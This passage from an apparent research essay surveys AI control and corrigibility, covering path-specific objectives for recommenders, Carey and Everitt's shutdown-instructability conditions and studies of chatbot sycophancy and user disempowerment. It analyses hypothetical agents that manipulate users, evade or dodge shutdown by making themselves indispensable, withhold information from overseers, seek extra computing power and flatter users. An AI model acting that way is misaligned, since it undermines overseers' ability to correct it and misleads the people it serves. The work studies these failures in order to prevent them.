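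In the recommender simulation, a population of small neural networks chooses which of ten types of article to show to ten types of user. A network earns a point for each click. Users who click become more loyal, meaning they turn up more often. By assumption, users also become more interested in whatever type of article they see. Every ten steps, selection replaces the weakest networks with copies of the strongest. A network does well if its users have become easy to predict, so selection can favour networks that make their users more predictable.

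Krueger and his colleagues stress that the drift in interests is built into their setup. They found that population-based training made predictions more accurate and also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in networks with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a system has to predict fairly well before it can benefit from this incentive.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt ran the simulation for 2,000 steps and treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust. They changed only the score that selection used. Instead of the clicks that users gave, it counted the clicks they would have given with substituted preferences. They tried each kind of baseline:

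- For the policy baseline, they used the preferences that users would have developed if the system had recommended articles at random.
- For the state baseline, they assumed that each type of user came to like its favourite kind of article slightly more at every step.
- For the fixed state, they used the preferences that users had at the beginning.

Across 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy stayed about the same. Loyalty changed as fast as before, as the researchers intended, and training took less than 15% longer.

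Krueger and his colleagues' own remedy was to keep moving each network to a different set of users, so that it would not benefit from having changed them. This worked in their simpler tests but failed in the recommender. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried it, it slowed the drift in users' preferences at first, but only because it slowed learning. Later it made the networks more accurate, and preferences drifted further.

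None of the path-specific versions stopped the drift. Even a system that recommended articles at random changed its users' preferences somewhat, because these users grow fonder of anything they see. Their preferences change faster when they see the same topic more often, and an accurate recommender repeats topics more. So the new objective reduced the drift that came from selection for influence, but not the drift that came from recommending accurately.

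Slower drift also does not mean that users were better off. In the ice-cream problem, the researchers could check the agent's behaviour against a penalty that represented what they cared about. They offered no such check here, explaining that as designers they do not really understand what good behaviour towards users' preferences would be.

### Stability

For the method to make an agent safe, the delicate state must also be stable, meaning that influence on it is unlikely to do harm when the agent has no incentive to exert that influence. The paper compares such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. Similarly, in computer security, a program that makes its owner type out a full command before it deletes her files protects her from accidental deletion but not from an intruder, while a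 password protects her from both. Path-specific objectives suit states that are safe from accidental influence but not from deliberate influence.

Random recommendations are enough to shift the simulated preferences, so they aren't stable, but real preferences might be. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think for themselves and influences pull them in many directions. They add that this could fail if the content a user finds most interesting, given her present view of the world, would also radicalise her. A recommender that merely shows her what she finds interesting would then radicalise her without gaining anything from the change. This is close to Armstrong and Gorman's worry about variables that share information with utility, and the paper leaves it to future work.

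An example from Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, shows how much path-specific objectives depend on the stability condition. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Most of us would hold him responsible for the car, but on the paper's definition he didn't intend to destroy it, because he would have set the fire even if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway. The definition captures what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent is broader and includes side effects that the person knew were almost certain. A path-specific objective can prevent an agent from directly intending to change someone's beliefs, but it doesn't prevent the agent from knowingly changing them as a side effect.

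Work from 2025 gives some reason to doubt that users are stable by nature. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow recommendations closely even when these are random. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models an opinion as a number from −1 (against some proposal) to 1 (in favour). If a user starts at $x_0$, the site keeps showing her articles at $u_0$ and she always clicks, her opinion approaches

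$$\eta x_0 + (1-\eta)u_0,$$

where $\eta$ is the lasting weight of her original opinion. Take a user who starts firmly against the proposal, at −1, and sees only articles in favour of it, at 1. If $\eta$ is 0.25, she ends up at 0.5, moderately in favour. The recommendations don't respond to her at all in this calculation, so the site needs no incentive to persuade her. In the same model, a user who gradually cuts down her use of the site returns to her original opinion.

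These results come from two mathematical models, neither of which establishes how strongly real feeds affect people. But they suggest that stability depends partly on what users do to protect themselves. This matters for the decision to treat loyalty as robust, because a recommender that still gains by bringing people back more often has an incentive to weaken the habit that protects this user, even if it gains nothing from the change in her opinions.

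A single example can show that something is unstable, but showing that something is stable is much harder, and the researchers call this an open challenge. Anything that can be manipulated can be harmed by some behaviour, so stability always depends on which behaviours are likely and how much harm they do. The researchers think it is most reasonable to assume stability for things that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences.

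### Penalising the change itself

If side effects are the problem, designers could penalise them. Carey defines an impact incentive for this purpose. Let $W$ be the variable of concern, $\pi'$ a baseline policy and $\delta$ a measure of distance. An impact incentive on $W$ exists if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\delta\big(W_{\pi}(\varepsilon),\,W_{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big) > c$$

for some setting $\varepsilon$ of the model's random terms, where $c$ is a threshold above zero. In plain words, an agent that does its job as well as possible will in some circumstances move $W$ further than the threshold from where the baseline policy would have left it. Whether the agent profits from that movement is irrelevant. The walker on the narrow path and the radicalised user both count.

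An impact measure subtracts a penalty from utility in proportion to this distance. As the earlier extremism example showed, this penalty creates a new instrumental control incentive, because it gives the agent a reason to keep people from changing. A path-specific objective, by contrast, permits drift as a side effect.

Suppose a reader's interest in gardening is 2 on a ten-point scale, and one good article about allotments raises it to 6. Inert posts would have left it at 2, and the recommender loses half a point for each point her interest is away from that baseline. If it carries on as usual, it gets six clicks and loses 2 points, for a score of 4. If it mixes in posts about slugs and potato blight until her interest falls back to 2, it gets five clicks and loses nothing, for a score of 5, so it chooses to show her those posts. A path-specific recommender that holds her interest at its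 present value has no incentive to do this, because in its simulation her interest stays at 6 whatever it shows her, and the slug posts only lose it a click.

Carey therefore recommends the two methods for different situations. A path-specific objective is appropriate if designers object to manipulation but don't mind users discovering new interests. An impact measure is better if designers have a clear idea of how the variable should behave and want to prevent any departure from it, including those caused by other people. Requiring designers to know how the variable should behave gives up the main attraction of the delicate-state approach, which was that nobody had to specify this.

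A practical advantage of an impact measure is that designers don't need to know what any one person would have thought. They can run an experiment to measure the distribution of opinions among users of the system and the distribution under the baseline policy, then compare the two. This has the same limitation as the randomised trial described earlier, because opposite changes in different users can cancel out and leave the penalty at zero.

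*Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting influence instead of penalizing it. Under its principle of "bounded influence", designers limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences in total, relative to a baseline policy, and how far it may shift them in any single step. This would allow the article about allotments and prevent a rapid conversion. But a system that still gains from influence could use the permitted shift for whichever changes bring the most clicks, so the limit seems to work better alongside a path-specific objective than as a substitute for one. The proposal especially targets shifts that leave people worse off, and applying that condition requires someone to judge which preferences are better to have.

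### What designers would need to know

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge practical obstacles. Designers must draw a causal graph, although it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables. They must also observe the delicate state at least in part, which is hard when that state is something like a belief. Outside a simulation, they must rely on causal assumptions that experiments can't fully check.

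Two years later, Carey could point to few attempts to use the method in practice. To apply it to a recommender, designers need either the system's own causal model of how it manipulates people or good data on how preferences develop naturally. He notes that most leading systems don't use explicit causal models and that data about users can be expensive. Jonathan Richens and Everitt argue that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned that environment's causal structure. Carey replies that real systems don't cope with every change, and that whatever they have learned may be spread over millions of numerical weights and hard to extract. He adds that a redesigned system may perform worse than the original.

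These obstacles might shrink as methods for interpreting neural networks improve. The remaining difficulty on the researchers' list, deciding what is delicate, is of a different kind. They call it "a complicated ethical decision", and their framework has no procedure for making it.

### Who decides what is delicate

In the recommender simulation, the researchers assumed, as many people would, that it is improper to try to influence users' preferences but fine to build their loyalty through good service. But in Krueger and his colleagues' version of the simulation, the users typically ended up all of one type within a few hundred steps, as the system served that type well and the others stopped coming. A designer who thought a news site should serve everybody would object to that result. A user who opens an app forty times a day may also object to her loyalty more than to any change in her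 taste in articles.

The Go program from the beginning shows how much depends on this classification. If its designers mark the servers as delicate and leave the stones as robust, the program gains by protecting its stones and gains nothing by protecting its servers, which is what the owners want. The method gets the right answer because the designers supplied it, so somebody has to change the servers' classification when the tournament organiser asks the owners to make sure the program survives power cuts.

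The classification is also coarse because it applies to whole variables. If a man wishes he liked mushrooms, a recommender that treats his tastes as delicate won't deliberately help him, and neither would the earlier designs that Ashton and Franklin criticised. Marking everything delicate as a precaution doesn't work either, because if clicks are delicate too, the recommender can't raise its score through its choice of posts and has no incentive to choose one post over another.

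So the method still relies on a form of endorsement. The user no longer has to judge each change in her opinions, but a designer has to judge which parts of her life a machine may deliberately use. That does seem easier to judge. Someone can be sure that a company shouldn't profit from changing her politics without knowing what her politics should be. The designer also decides before the system runs, when it can't yet influence the decision, and other people can inspect the list and argue about it.

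The main weakness is that the designer decides what goes on the list of delicate things. Armstrong and Gorman's amoral social media company would have no reason to include opinions. Its users could write the list themselves, or a regulator could do it for them. Users would write the first list before the system had influenced their judgment, but by the time they revised it for the second version, they would have spent a year or two reading what the first version chose for them, which could have influenced their revisions.

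## Keeping the principal able to object

Whoever writes a list of delicate variables has to anticipate what an agent might do. A user who can switch the agent off has less to anticipate, because she can watch what it does and refuse to let it continue. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the conditions under which this power protects her. They concern whether she would refuse when needed and whether her refusal would take effect, and they don't require her to have endorsed anything.

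The underlying idea is corrigibility, which Nate Soares and colleagues described informally in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists people's attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent repairs it or at least reports the fault. When it builds other agents, it preserves people's ability to correct it.

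Carey and Everitt formalise this for a single instruction, the request to shut down. They expect this case to be key to the general one, since a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction. They add that a long interaction can be treated as a series of moments at which the system might shut down.

### A chatbot and its off switch

Their example is a highly capable chatbot whose training rewards it for the time a person spends talking to it. It makes one decision before she gives her instruction, which is whether to manipulate her, and another afterwards, which is whether to shut down. The model has five variables:

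- $L$ is what the user values. It is 1 if the conversation is good for her and 0 if it is bad for her, with equal probability.
- $M$ is 1 if the chatbot manipulates her and 0 if it does not.
- $H$ is her instruction, where 1 means "carry on" and 0 means "shut down". Without manipulation it equals $L$. Manipulation reverses it, so she asks for the opposite of what is good for her.
- $S$ is 1 if the chatbot carries on and 0 if it shuts down.
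- $U$ is her utility, $S(2L-1)$. She gains 1 from a conversation that is good for her, loses 1 from a bad one, and gets 0 if the chatbot shuts down.

Four of the chatbot's possible policies give these results:

| What the chatbot does | Her utility if the chat is good for her | Her utility if it is bad for her | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone and obeys | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Manipulates her and does the opposite of what she asks | 1 | 0 | ½ |
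| Manipulates her and obeys | 0 | −1 | −½ |
| Leaves her alone and always carries on | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The chatbot in the second row manipulates her into giving the opposite of her honest instruction and then disobeys it. The two reversals cancel out, so it stops exactly when stopping is good for her. If only the outcome matters, she has as much reason to endorse this chatbot as the honest one. The chatbot can get the answer right because her manipulated request is as informative as an honest one to anyone who knows it is reversed.

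Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if the human's expected utility is at least zero. Even the chatbot that never stops meets this standard, although it harms half its users, because expected utility is an average and the other half's gains offset the harm.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent is obedient if it is certain to shut down when asked:

$$P^\pi(S=0\mid do(H=0))=1.$$

$do(H=0)$ means that we set the request to "shut down" by intervention, whatever the human would have said. An agent therefore can't pass the test by making sure nobody asks it to shut down. Shutdown also includes any other agents it has created, so a chatbot that closes one window and continues in another has not obeyed.

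Obedience is worth little if the human gives the wrong instruction. Vigilance is the condition that she requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue is worse in expectation. Write $pa^H$ for the information she has when she gives her instruction, and $U_{S=0}$ for the utility she would get if the agent shut down. She is vigilant if

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[U\mid pa^H]<\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}\mid pa^H]\implies H=0.$$

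The agent must act so that the principal is vigilant with probability one. False alarms don't count against her, so she is vigilant if she always asks for shutdown, though doing so isn't very sensible. If she knows more about what the agent will do, she can ask less often and still be vigilant. If lies lead her to keep a harmful agent running, she is no longer vigilant.

An agent could still escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose a hospital hands its prescriptions to an agent that deletes the old records. The agent runs the system badly, at a cost of 10, but switching it off would now cost 50. A vigilant administrator leaves it running. Caution closes this loophole by requiring that the human could shut the agent down without ending up below zero on average:

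$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}]\ge 0.$$

Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. All four chatbots are cautious, because shutting any of them down leaves the user with zero utility. The chatbot that manipulates and obeys does not ensure vigilance, because users ask it to continue even when the chat is bad for them. The chatbot that always continues is not obedient.

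Manipulating and reversing also fails the obedience test, but it passes the vigilance test, because the definition of vigilance compares shutdown with what the agent will in fact do. This chatbot will stop whenever stopping is better for her, so she never needs to ask, and her garbled request doesn't count as a lapse in vigilance. Vigilance is therefore a weaker protection against manipulation than the word suggests, and here obedience has to provide the missing protection.

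### Why the conditions guarantee a benefit

The proof divides the human's possible situations into two groups. One group, $A$, contains the situations in which letting the agent continue is worse in expectation than shutdown, given what she knows.

1. In a situation outside $A$, letting the agent continue is at least as good for her as shutdown. That follows from how we defined $A$.
2. In a situation inside $A$, vigilance means that she asks for shutdown, and obedience means that the agent shuts down. Her expected utility is then exactly what shutdown gives her.
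3. So in every situation she does at least as well as she would if the agent shut down. Averaging over all of them gives $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U]\ge\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}]$.
4. Caution says that the right-hand side is at least zero, so her expected utility is too.

The hospital example shows why the last step needs caution. As step 3 implies, the administrator does better than she would by shutting the agent down, but she still ends up at minus 10.

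How useful the guarantee is depends on where zero utility is set. Carey and Everitt treat zero as a neutral level and note that one can shift any utility function so that zero marks whatever level is required. If a principal sets zero at how well off she was before buying the agent, the guarantee is useful. If she sets it at being better off than with any rival product, the guarantee is stronger, but the agent may have no way to be cautious.

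### Good results without obedience

Constant supervision of an agent is often impractical. An alternative is an agent that stops when its principal would want it to, even if she doesn't ask. Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down in every situation in $A$, whether or not she requests it. Combined with caution, shutdown alignment also guarantees a benefit. The same proof applies, because step 2 now holds without her request.

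Every shutdown-instructable agent is shutdown aligned, but not every shutdown-aligned agent is shutdown instructable. The chatbot that manipulates and reverses is shutdown aligned, since it works out what its user values and stops when it should. But her "no" has no authority over it, because it treats her instruction only as evidence about her values, as it would a change in her pulse. Shutdown alignment is close to hypothetical consent, because the agent does what she would have asked for if she were thinking clearly. Enoch's example of the salt applies here too, since the right to end the conversation belongs to the user, and the chatbot doesn't gain that right by correctly guessing when she would want to end it.

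Carey and Everitt prove that, under some conditions, an agent can be shutdown aligned only if it ensures that the human is vigilant and then obeys the requests she actually makes. The result applies to a cautious agent that sometimes carries on and whose own decision determines whether it shuts down. The agent must also be uncertain about her values in such a way that, when she asks for shutdown or has failed to be vigilant, it can't rule out that shutdown is better. The theorem doesn't apply to the manipulating chatbot because, once it has reversed her instruction, it knows exactly what is good for her.

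There would be little reason to worry about an agent that knew its principal's values that well. The more realistic danger is an agent that is confident but wrong about them, and the theorem gives no protection against that.

### If she changed her mind

One way to test whether a person controls an agent is to suppose that she wanted something else. Alexander Turner proposed this test in 2020, called it non-obstruction, and suggested that it is the underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems. In a comment, Michael Dennis conjectured that corrigibility might be the only way to pass the test.

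Carey and Everitt's version covers various ways the human's utility function might have been different, each with a matching change in what she asks for. For example, a user who came to dislike the chatbot would ask it to stop. The agent is non-obstructive if, after each change, she does at least as well in expectation as she would if it shut down.

They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. The restriction is needed because a principal who changes her mind can also fail to pay attention. For example, someone who enjoyed the chatbot never had to watch it, and may still not watch it after it has become bad for her.

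One direction of the proof repeats steps 1 to 3 above. For the other, suppose there is a small chance that the agent disobeys. We can then imagine a human who minds disobedience so much that she would have been better off without the agent. If the chance is one in a thousand and the loss is a million, her expected loss from disobedience is 1,000. The same construction works for a lapse of vigilance. The definitions therefore require certainty, and no weaker version would support the theorem. Real changes of mind are seldom so extreme, so a very reliable agent may be good enough for the changes anyone expects.

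The chatbot that manipulates and reverses fails this test. Suppose its user comes to care only about being obeyed, gaining 1 if it follows her instruction and losing 1 if it doesn't. It never does, so she gets minus 1. If it always shut down, it would comply with half her instructions by accident, and she would average 0. While what she wanted matched the chatbot's estimate, she couldn't tell that she wasn't in control.

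Non-obstruction resembles the unanimity rule of Carroll and colleagues, except that each version of the person gives their own instruction, so the versions needn't all accept the same behaviour. An agent that shows conspiracy theories only while its user wants them can satisfy both the Bob who hates them and the Bob who believes them. Non-obstruction therefore avoids unanimity's tendency to permit only inaction. But it ignores what caused each change of mind, so it doesn't penalise an agent for turning one Bob into the other.

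Non-obstruction also does not require caution. The hospital's agent meets the non-obstruction condition because the administrator is better off keeping it than shutting it down, whatever she thinks of how it made itself necessary.

### What a shutdown-instructable agent may still do

Shutdown instructability covers the requirements in the 2015 description of corrigibility about shutting down, keeping the shutdown button working and creating other agents, but it covers the ban on manipulation only in part. Carey and Everitt admit that an agent could still influence the human's mood, her preferences, or her instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good at the same time.

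In their example, an agent cures cancer but also manipulates someone into granting it more computing power. Suppose the cure is worth 100 to her and the manipulation does her 30 worth of harm. Letting the agent continue is worth 70 and shutting it down is worth nothing, so a vigilant person lets it continue. She would much prefer the cure without the manipulation, but the conditions protect only her ability to refuse both together. An agent could even manipulate her into being vigilant, perhaps by frightening her, if its other work made up for the harm.

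Letting the principal object at every step helps less than one might hope, because the expected utility of continuing includes everything the agent will do later. A cure due next year can outweigh a manipulation today, and another tomorrow. A separate right to refuse the computing power would help more, but designers would then have to extend the conditions to that instruction and to any other instruction worth protecting.

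### Manipulation as intentional and covert influence

Designers might prefer to forbid manipulation directly, but that requires a definition. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Ward and colleagues (2023) cite a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence. They think content recommenders can meet this definition, because training typically leads recommenders to influence users by any means that works, including appeals to bias and emotion.

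The definition of intention that Ward and colleagues apply to the burning garage excludes side effects. Their recommender example shows why manipulation involves more than intention. A user prefers either comedy or drama, and the system has that information. It can show her what she prefers or something addictive. She watches in both cases, and the system scores 1 whenever she watches. The helpful and manipulative policies are both optimal, and under both the system intends her to watch. The outcomes differ only for a hypothetical user who isn't tempted by addictive material and would watch under the helpful policy but not the manipulative one.

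The distinction therefore depends on the word "covert", and Chris Lakin, a commenter on the post, doubted that the word could support it. He argued that anything might appeal to the biases and emotions of the wrong person, so any line between covert and open influence will be subjective or will rest on arbitrary social norms. Everitt replied that the recommender's training gives it no reason to avoid covert means, which may be the easiest route to reward, so it could use them without aiming to be covert. That explains how a system could come to manipulate people, but it doesn't answer Lakin's objection. Lakin responded that he wasn't sure there was any difference between using covert means and not using them.

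Lakin suggested defining manipulation by a boundary. A bacterium controls what enters it through channels in its membrane, and something that stabs through the membrane bypasses that control. A person's senses and her interpretation of what she perceives would form a similar membrane, and manipulation would be influence that bypasses it. Everitt said that by "covert" he roughly meant influence that bypasses rational deliberation, and that if someone can define this properly, the distinction exists. He doubted that the membrane would add much, because covert and ordinary messages both arrive through the eyes and ears, so one must already know which is which to draw the boundary.

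Everitt's second reply is better, but it has the same difficulty as Chwang's view of brainwashing. The slanted selection of true stories in the earlier example is covert, but it doesn't bypass the reader's reasoning. The definition may also be too narrow because Ashton and Franklin hold that someone can be manipulated while fully knowing how it is happening.

Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability through behaviour and its consequences, which avoids these questions. The 2015 description forbids an *attempt* to manipulate, so a faithful formal version would need an account of intent. The behavioural version doesn't require access to an agent's internal workings or the assumption that it maximises a utility. It also covers an agent that misleads someone unintentionally, which a path-specific objective doesn't prevent.

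### Whether vigilance brings the regress back

An agent can't satisfy vigilance by winning approval. If a campaign persuades a woman to keep a harmful agent running, she has failed to be vigilant, even if she speaks warmly of it. The definition relies on the utility function as an outside standard, not on her own verdict. There is therefore no need to ask whether she would endorse that verdict, and the endorsement regress doesn't start.

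The regress can return when we ask where that utility function comes from. In the chatbot's model, no arrow runs from manipulation to the user's values, so the chatbot can change what she asks for but not what is good for her. A real chatbot might make her want longer conversations. If her utility follows her new wants, continuing really is better for her, and she can be perfectly vigilant without ever objecting. If her utility stays with her old wants, she is locked in to them, and vigilance would require her to stop a chatbot she has come to value for good reasons. The proof works for either utility function, so it can't help us choose between them.

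A similar problem arises when the agent withholds information from the principal. Suppose its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 1 to her and a 10% chance of being worth −5, and the agent knows which it will be. If it told her, she would stop the bad plans and get 0.9 on average. If it keeps quiet, letting the plan continue is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. Shutdown is worth 0, so she counts as vigilant when she lets every plan go ahead, including those she would have stopped had she known.

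Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't withhold information to avoid shutdown. This example suggests that the claim is too strong. Vigilance rules out silence that leaves her worse off on average than shutdown would, but it allows silence that only reduces her gain.

Even so, this is better than the endorsement test, which let an agent do any amount of harm as long as the principal approved afterward. Once somebody has fixed the utility function independently of the agent, the harm is limited, because the principal's average utility can't fall below zero.

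### Building such an agent

Older proposals try to make an agent indifferent to whether someone asks it to shut down. Under utility indifference, an agent that expects a utility of 10 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down receives an extra 10 when asked, so it gains nothing by encouraging or preventing the request. But it then plans as though no request will come, and may create other agents that won't shut down. Causal indifference fixes this by having the agent plan for both possibilities while ignoring its influence over which one happens. Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep the human informed, so neither ensures vigilance unless we assume that an agent with no interest in misleading her won't do so.

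Another approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, aims at shutdown alignment by giving the agent the task of serving the human's values while it learns what they are. But the agent may ignore the human's instructions if she doesn't always act rationally, or if it started with mistaken assumptions about her values, which is when she most needs it to listen.

Carey and Everitt's algorithm finds a policy that meets all three of their conditions, if one exists, and maximises an ordinary reward among such policies. Its weakness is that two of the conditions, vigilance and caution, refer to the human's true utility function. Anybody who had that function could build an agent to maximise it, and Carey and Everitt concede that an algorithm which needs it is not a satisfactory solution. They hope designers can approximate the conditions by other means, such as AI advisers that debate a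 plan's merits, tools that detect lying, and penalties that favour small or reversible effects. They expect some of these to fall short because vigilance must be certain.

Obedience doesn't depend on anyone's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power is enough to stop a simple program, but it could be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, or useless if the system has delegated its work to other agents.

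More recent work focuses on the agent's goal. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives an agent no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to that goal, and describes a way to make other goals corrigible. According to the paper's plain-language summary, the method rewards each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected any updates, so resisting an update earns no extra reward. In simple navigation puzzles and with language models that write code, systems trained this way accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when no update came.

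These results are more about obedience than vigilance. A goal can be corrigible in Hudson's sense without giving the agent any reason to tell people what they would need to know before asking for an update. Looking back on the work in his thesis, Carey lists this as an open problem. He calls for a theory of how to assure vigilance, and in particular how to give an AI system an incentive to supply its overseer with all the information that vigilance requires.

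## What people approve and permit in practice

Real users may not be vigilant, and they may approve something they would once have refused because an agent has influenced them. The best evidence so far on how often this happens comes from chatbot users' ratings and from programmers' responses when a coding agent asks for permission.

### Ratings of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could leave someone "situationally disempowered", meaning that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The study isn't independent of Anthropic, which two of the four authors give as their affiliation.

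A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has potential for reality distortion if the chatbot confirms a delusion, for value judgement distortion if the user lets the chatbot decide who is right or wrong, and for action distortion if she lets it make decisions such as what to write to her partner. A doctor has similar power over a patient, and whether it harms the patient depends on how the doctor uses it.

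A small language model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for each kind of potential on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a comparison with human raters, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with both "mild" and "severe".

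Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

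Because these events are so rare, small labelling errors can greatly distort their estimated rate. If the model wrongly labelled one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, the estimated rate would be 0.05% even if no conversations were actually severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

The chatbot distorted reality more often by agreeing too readily than by inventing things, which was rare. It told people who suspected surveillance that the evidence "CONFIRMED" it, and they came back with larger suspicions. It called people's partners toxic or narcissistic, and wrote romantic messages that users seem to have sent unchanged. Users had usually asked for this, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "what should I say". A user who asks for a message permits the chatbot to write one, but she hasn't necessarily agreed to let it decide what she wants from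 the relationship.

To find out how people rated such conversations, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, and this pattern held across subjects.

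Some conversations showed signs that distortion had actually occurred. Ratings were still above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief because of the chatbot, but far below average when they had apparently acted against their own values or made judgements that weren't really their own. The signs in those low-rated conversations often included regret, as when someone who had sent a message drafted by Claude wrote "it wasn't me".

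The high and low ratings in the study come from different conversations. The study identified the poorly rated ones partly by the users' regret, so their low ratings are unsurprising. It didn't follow anyone over time or ask anyone to rate a conversation twice, so it can't show that people like the advice at first and change their minds later.

The high ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs are more telling because they are a real case of the endorsement regress. If a chatbot convinces someone of a conspiracy, that person has every reason to be grateful for the conversation. In the December sample, roughly 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs of such beliefs, and most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. About 270 conversations showed signs of distorted action. The true numbers may well be higher, since users who regret something seldom return to the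 same conversation to say so.

These ratings don't show that users prefer to be disempowered. Conversations about relationships may also be warmer or more useful in ways that earn good ratings, and nobody rated the answers a more cautious chatbot would have given. A thumbs-up isn't consent either, and the classifier's label may differ from the user's own judgement on reflection. For example, a woman whose break-up message Claude wrote may think a month later that it said exactly what she meant.

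People also seem least able to give valid consent where the risk is greatest. About one conversation in 300 had signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual distortion were more common when the user was vulnerable, depended on the chatbot, was attached to it or treated it as an authority. These are correlations, but they are a reason not to rely on approval from the people a chatbot can most easily influence.

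Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

### From ratings to training

Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, a program that predicts which of several answers people would prefer. If the preference model has learned users' apparent taste for disempowering answers, training could make the chatbot produce more of them. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference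 model pick the best from samples of increasing size.

Using the preference model to choose from more answers did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones, so it didn't strengthen the tendency but gave no real protection against it. This result covers one preference model and a set of prompts that the researchers had selected for being difficult. It is milder than the result of Williams and colleagues, whose chatbots learned to encourage harmful behaviour when trained directly on simulated users' ratings.

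### Experiments with flattering assistants

Ratings of real conversations don't show what similar people would have thought after different advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) make that comparison in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They study "social sycophancy", their term for affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image. They first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

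Two experiments then measured how such answers affect people. In one, 804 participants read about a dispute in which the forum had blamed the person asking. They also read an AI response that either affirmed that person or agreed with the forum, then answered questions as if they were that person. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers randomly gave each participant a flattering or a non-flattering version. The table compares the average answers of participants who received flattering responses with those of participants who did not, on seven-point scales.

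| Measure | Someone else's dispute | Participant's own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 1.45 points lower (28%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |
| Rated quality of the responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Repairing the conflict meant, for example, apologising or changing one's behaviour. Participants who were flattered also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The effects barely changed after accounting for participants' personality, demographics and attitudes to AI.

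The flattery both changed people's view of their own conduct and raised their opinion of the adviser. A designer who consulted only the ratings would choose the flattering model, even though the difference in quality ratings is modest. Each participant interacted with only one version, so the experiments show that flattery earned higher ratings, but not that people would choose it after seeing both.

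The experiments don't show what participants would have thought without AI advice, because the comparison group received it too. In the first experiment, the comparison group's advice agreed with the forum, so part of the two-point gap may come from that advice persuading people they were wrong. The interpretation again depends on the choice of baseline. Someone who thinks honest criticism is the right baseline will read the gap as harm from flattery, but the data don't require that reading.

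In the second experiment, the forum had judged similar disputes but not the participants' own, and some participants may have been in the right. Participants also reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they did. However, people discussing their own quarrel are much closer to ordinary users than people imagining themselves in a stranger's place, and the effect on them was smaller but still clear.

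In an exploratory analysis, the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's point of view, so it left out some of what participants needed to judge both the quarrel and the advice. Regardless of who was right in the dispute, the flattered participants' high ratings are poor evidence that they would have approved of the advice after hearing the other side.

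### OpenAI's written rules

Developers can't learn from ratings which influence to avoid, so they also write rules. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave, and the *Model Release Notes* summarise the revisions. In September 2025 the company added a principle for agents that act in the world. It compares the assistant to a consultant whose contract lists the agreed work. The assistant may act only if the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed on which actions, subgoals and costs are permitted.

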